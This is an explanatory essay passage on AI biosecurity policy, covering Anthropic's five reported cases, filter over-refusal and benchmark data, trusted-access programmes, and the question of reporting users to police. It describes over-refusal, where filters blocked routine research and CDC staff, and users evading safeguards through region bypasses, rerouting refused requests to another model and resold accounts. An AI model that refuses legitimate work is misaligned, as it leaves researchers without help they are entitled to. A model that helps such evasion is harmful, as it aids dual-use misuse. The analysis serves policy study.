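Mistakes are also harder to correct once a model can be downloaded. Anthropic can train a new classifier within hours of learning about a jailbreak, and it loosened Fable 5's filter two months after launch. Reflection can publish a safer version of Beam, but anyone who has downloaded the first version can keep using it.

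## Judging who is asking: access for researchers, bans and reports to the authorities

A company that runs its own model can see a user's account, past conversations, roughly where their traffic comes from and sometimes their employer. It can use this information to give vetted researchers fuller answers, and to ban or report users it considers dangerous. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot tell who is using them, so it cannot treat those users differently.

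### Why the text of a request may not be enough

A vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme may both want to know how a virus gets past the immune system, the laboratory to weaken the virus and the weapons programme to strengthen it. If both type the same question, even a better classifier cannot tell from the wording which of them is asking.

Asking users about their purpose helps only a little, because they can lie and some may not know it themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Anthropic also treats an openly stated wish to do harm as a sign that the user is not very sophisticated. Screening for stated intent might identify someone who wants to poison their parents, but almost never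 a state.

Account information can help identify dangerous users when the text of their questions doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 honest researchers and ten people from weapons programmes all ask the same question. Judging from the text alone, the chance that any one of them is dangerous is about one in a thousand. Now suppose that eight of the ten hide their employer and location, and that 2% of the honest researchers do too, perhaps because they value their privacy. Of the 208 people who hide these details, eight are dangerous, or one in 26. This is a good reason to investigate them, but a company that banned them all would ban 200 honest researchers.

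### Anthropic's five biological cases

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. As far as the company knows, it is the first private firm to publish such evidence about its own platform. The users had bypassed controls meant to block access from regions where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic did not name the researchers, their institutions or their countries.

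The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause months of severe pain, in ways that could make it spread more easily and resist the immune system. They appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with civilian or military affiliations. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model.

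Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and told the affected AI companies and government authorities. The platform's operator was back within days. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit some of the written results. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the New York Times reporter Volz quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

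In the second case, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher seemed to belong to a credible institution. The work could help scientists recognise a natural pandemic strain early, but it could also help someone create a pandemic strain. Anthropic's classifiers kept the researcher from using its stronger models, so the whole exchange took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited help, mostly with clerical work on data and partly with planning.

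That case is a rare practical test of Anthropic's decision to put weaker safeguards on less capable models. The company considers the outcome a success because its classifiers denied the researcher better help. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and someone who sends thousands of messages presumably finds the answers useful.

The third account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application for a state-associated laboratory's research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Opus 5 also answers the biology requests that Fable 5's filter diverts, so the people who make them can still get a great deal of help.

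The last two cases concerned toxins. One researcher collected data on animal venoms and used it to design new molecules, saying the aim was to find painkillers and other medicines. The same data could have helped someone design paralysing agents. The other researcher redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports. The vagueness might have been an attempt to hide dangerous work, or ordinary secrecy about unpublished research. Anthropic's classifiers let most of this through by design, because they are meant to keep novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential.

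Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for breaking its rules on supported regions, so it did not have to decide whether the research itself was acceptable. It would have to decide that if a scientist in a supported country did the same work under their own name.

Anthropic describes the people involved in these cases as working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. According to Volz, Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the findings before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced models. The published evidence supports Anthropic's more cautious description. It shows that state-linked scientists hid their identities to get help with dual-use work, but scientists in an unsupported region would have to hide their location even to study a harmless microbe.

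Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders cannot check how it sorted them, because the details they would need could expose innocent people or teach dangerous techniques.

### What blocking costs

The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. The article covers the incident in one sentence, so it is unclear how long the problem lasted or whether it delayed the response. As the main US public health agency, the CDC has as strong a claim to access as almost any user, and its staff have little time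 to apply for an exemption during an outbreak. Developers should arrange access for public health agencies before they turn on a strict filter.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in July, suggests that such refusals are common. It tested 16 AI agents, each a different combination of a model and the software that runs it, on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that concealed a biological hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous tasks. Nearly every agent refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

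On this benchmark, then, the tasks a system refused were usually slightly more likely to be harmless than the tasks it accepted. Systems that refused many routine tasks also tended to refuse many hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Wintermute and colleagues think the wording of the request causes both kinds of refusal. If a company makes such a filter stricter to catch more hazards, it will also turn away more researchers.

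Most refusals came from the companies' separate filters, which blocked requests before they reached the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 itself declined only 4% of the routine tasks, while its filter blocked 40%. When the researchers asked models to judge whether a task was safe instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok caught between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hidden hazards, compared with 13% before. But in one setup GPT-5.5 itself also rejected 20% of the routine tasks. Being told to look for danger may have made it more likely to reject any task, though the sample is small because filters blocked so many requests.

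The benchmark was bound to make filters look bad. In the hazardous requests, its authors hid the danger in attached data and avoided alarming words, while many of the routine tasks mentioned pathogens or toxins. Real attackers might be equally careful, but the results don't show how often filters refuse ordinary biologists. Several authors work for LatchBio, which sells software to biologists and would benefit from looser filters. The authors acknowledge that the routine tasks are not perfectly safe and that a developer could reasonably refuse some of them.

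LatchBio's separate test of free classifiers also supports this. Llama Guard 4 labelled each item it blocked with a category, and it applied the one for weapons of mass casualties to legitimate research 34 times and to real hazards only three times. It caught more hazards than any other free classifier tested, but mostly under a category for the abuse of computer code. A company that looked only at the number of blocked hazards would have missed this and might have trusted the classifier far too much.

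Researchers who are refused help may turn to another model. In *Same vaccine question, three AI models, different answers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a researcher describes getting substantially more help with a vaccine from the Chinese model DeepSeek than from the other models. The researcher then used DeepSeek to design part of the vaccine, and asks what a safeguard achieves if it only sends people to a system with looser rules. The safeguard may still be useful if the other system is less capable, because an attacker would get worse help. But so would honest researchers, and the company that refused them can no longer see what they are doing.

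Diverting a request to a weaker model is less restrictive than refusing it, but it can confound an experiment. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) advises researchers to record which model answered and when a filter switched them to another. Otherwise they might unknowingly compare results from different models.

The OpenAI executives who wanted fewer refusals had a point, because filters often refuse legitimate requests. But The Decoder reports that employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release. A general instruction to refuse less often is a poor remedy, because a developer can follow it by answering more questions of every kind, including those about making poisons. OpenAI could have loosened its rules for virology and medicine without changing its rule on toxin production.

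### Trusted access

Under trusted access, a company loosens restrictions for users whose identity and work it has checked. Anthropic concluded from its five cases that this is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities, because no classifier can reliably recognise a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work. Volz reports that Weber wants to go further and limit such tools entirely to trusted researchers.

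Anthropic says its Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with biology safeguards that block less. IntuitionLabs describes the programme as invite-only. Anthropic also says in *Expanding support for scientists* that it is working with the US government to give life science professionals access to Mythos-class models, and that it has enrolled the first participants. Other researchers in biology and chemistry are limited for now to Opus-class models. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* proposes giving advanced capabilities to trusted public-interest institutions so that they can prepare before a biological crisis.

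Anthropic says such access requires evidence from the account and the institution that a user is legitimate, and enough retained data to notice misuse later. Companies may find the second requirement harder to accept. A drug company's conversations with a chatbot can contain discoveries it has not yet patented, and many business customers pay for services that promise not to store their conversations. These customers would have to give up some of that confidentiality to get better answers.

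A company can check a whole laboratory by checking the person who runs it. For a separate subscription plan, Anthropic verifies a principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a laboratory at a university or nonprofit, who can then add the other researchers. This is quick, and the investigator knows the staff far better than an AI company could. But if a programme for dangerous biology worked this way, one careless or dishonest investigator could let in anyone. A stricter programme could relax the rules only for individual projects approved by a biosafety committee, which already reviews work at many institutions. The company would have to wait for the committee's decision, but the committee's members can question the scientist in person.

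Scientists at large, well-known institutions gain the most. An invite-only programme leaves out people nobody thinks to invite, such as independent researchers, new companies and scientists at small universities. It can also leave out whole countries. Chikungunya spreads mostly in the tropics, and some of the people with the most reason to study it may live where a company does not offer its models, or work at institutions an American reviewer has never heard of. Government involvement may improve the checks, since officials can consult intelligence that a company lacks, but it also lets foreign policy influence who may use the best tools for medicine.

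A company that offers trusted access to professional researchers still has to measure and reduce how often its public filter wrongly blocks other people's questions. A nurse or a parent cannot apply to a programme for researchers, and the company will hear fewer complaints about the filter once the most influential biologists have exemptions.

Someone could abuse the programme by stealing a verified account. In one of the criminal hacking cases that Anthropic published alongside the biological ones, an attacker used a single stolen access key to a model for about three weeks. A customer might also share or sell access, as the reseller in the smallpox-family case did with an ordinary account. A company can reduce both risks by limiting access to known devices and watching for sudden changes in how an account is used.

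A real scientist with a harmful purpose is much harder to guard against. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI held responsible for the anthrax letters, would probably have passed any check of identity and employer. The staff of Biopreparat also had real qualifications, and most could honestly have described their work as peaceful. Because verification confirms only identity and employer, a company still has to review what verified users do with the model, and should probably keep refusing some requests from everyone, such as help with releasing a pathogen among the public.

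### From a flagged request to the police

When a classifier flags a conversation, the company can refuse to answer, have somebody review the account, ban it, warn other companies or report the user to the police. The later steps are harder to reverse. A wrongly refused user loses an answer, while somebody wrongly reported to the police may lose a job or be arrested. A company should therefore want stronger evidence for each successive step.

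Anthropic's first case shows what human reviewers add to a filter. The classifier had blocked the request, and a company that relied on blocking alone might have stopped there, but reviewers noticed the link to a military institute and then found the platform behind it.

A ban may keep someone out only briefly, as it did with the operator who returned to Claude within days. Even a temporary ban delays an attacker, and banning a whole network delays them longer. But a ban also stops the company from learning more from the account. Anthropic points out that users sometimes reveal information useful to those who defend against biological threats, as the researcher with the vague progress reports did. A company that suspects a serious plot may therefore want to talk to the authorities before it bans anyone, because a ban could warn a suspect whom the police could otherwise have watched.

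Warning other AI companies makes sense when users send refused requests to a competitor, as the chikungunya platform did, but it also spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly suspects a virologist and passes on the name, the virologist could lose access to every leading model without learning why. Companies could limit the harm by sharing technical details of the accounts instead of accusations about people, and by letting each recipient make its own decision. They should also give banned users a way to appeal.

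A company may also deal with the police after a crime, as OpenAI says it did in the Charlotte case. Deciding whether to contact them beforehand is harder. Anthropic told government authorities about the chikungunya platform although nobody had stated a wish to harm anyone, while OpenAI banned the ChatGPT users in the Journal's report without telling the authorities. Scientists with state connections and the means to alter a virus may be more worrying than an anonymous person typing about ricin. But the ricin user had stated a purpose and named two victims, and local police are much better at dealing with that kind of threat than with a foreign laboratory.

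### What US law requires

As The Decoder notes, US law did not oblige OpenAI to report these users. Federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, but it has no similar rule for requests about poisons or biological weapons. A company can still choose to report. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that limits what some online services may disclose about their customers, lets them give information to the government if they believe in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. How far the act applies to chatbots is unsettled.

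State AI laws come closer to imposing a duty to report, but they mostly concern failures of the model. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, and to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, and a loss of control over a model that injures someone. Giving a user instructions for making ricin would not normally fit the definition. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also requires developers to report safety incidents.

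Two bills in Congress would change related rules, but neither would require a chatbot company to report a dangerous user. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a federal testing programme before release. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

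The wider debate has also centred on models. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, describe growing calls for the government to review new models instead of relying on voluntary consultations. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told them that the public needs to know somebody is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks. Such a review could show that a model readily explains how to make a poison, but it would not settle what to do about the person who asks.

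### Whether companies should have to report users

The safety argument for reporting users to the police is that the company may be the only one who knows about a threat. A ban does not protect the parents of a user who still wants to kill them, but the police can visit, warn the parents or search the house. In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June over violent content. Employees had considered telling the Canadian police, but the company decided that the account did not meet its standard for a report. It later loosened that standard. Nobody can be sure that a report would have prevented the shooting.

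A voluntary system also leaves the decision to a company with mixed motives, since reporting a user means admitting that the chatbot received a dangerous request and perhaps answered it. A legal duty would remove some of that discretion and make companies keep records that a regulator could inspect. Lawsuits such as the one from Charlotte could have a similar effect without a new law, though probably less consistently.

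Privacy is a serious objection to a duty to report, because people tell chatbots things they might not tell a friend. Someone troubled by violent thoughts may be looking for help, and could stop asking for it if the conversation might be reported to the police. Parents worried about a poisonous plant need to ask at once and without fear. A duty to report could also lead to a duty to search. American courts may treat a company that searches on the government's orders as an agent of the government, in which case the constitutional limits on searches would apply. The child abuse law avoids part of this problem by requiring companies to report what they find without requiring them to look. A rule about weapons could do the same, but it would then give companies a reason not to look.

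Mistakes are also likely. If a law punished companies for missing a dangerous user but not for reporting a harmless one, they would report almost everybody to protect themselves. The American clearinghouse for child abuse reports received more than 20 million in 2024, and investigators of those reports at least start with an image or message that is often itself illegal. A question about ricin is usually legal, so the police would have to work out what each user intended.

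A narrow duty to report seems defensible when a trained reviewer finds both a request for practical help and a credible sign that the user means to hurt someone. It would protect a company that reports in good faith or reasonably decides not to. The ricin exchange would probably qualify. Anthropic's five scientists would not, since none stated a wish to harm anybody. In such cases, voluntary contact with specialised government agencies makes more sense than a call to the local police. The duty would miss careful attackers who never reveal their purpose, but it would cover the people a company is most likely to be able to identify, and few innocent ones.

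### Controls outside the chatbot

Other controls apply when someone tries to obtain materials or do the work. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check who the customer is and compare orders with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins. However, the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, points out that not all private companies are required to screen orders, and that safeguards on leading AI models are also mostly voluntary. Export controls cover some toxins and equipment sent abroad, while the select agent rules and biosafety committees apply inside laboratories. These controls can obstruct someone who has to order genetic material or use a regulated laboratory. Most of them do not cover a toxin made by a common garden plant, because nobody needs to order DNA or get a committee's permission to grow the plant. The police can enforce the laws against making ricin only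 if they learn of an attempt. A chatbot's refusal, and a report when the user has threatened someone, therefore matter more for plant toxins than one would expect from the small number of possible victims.
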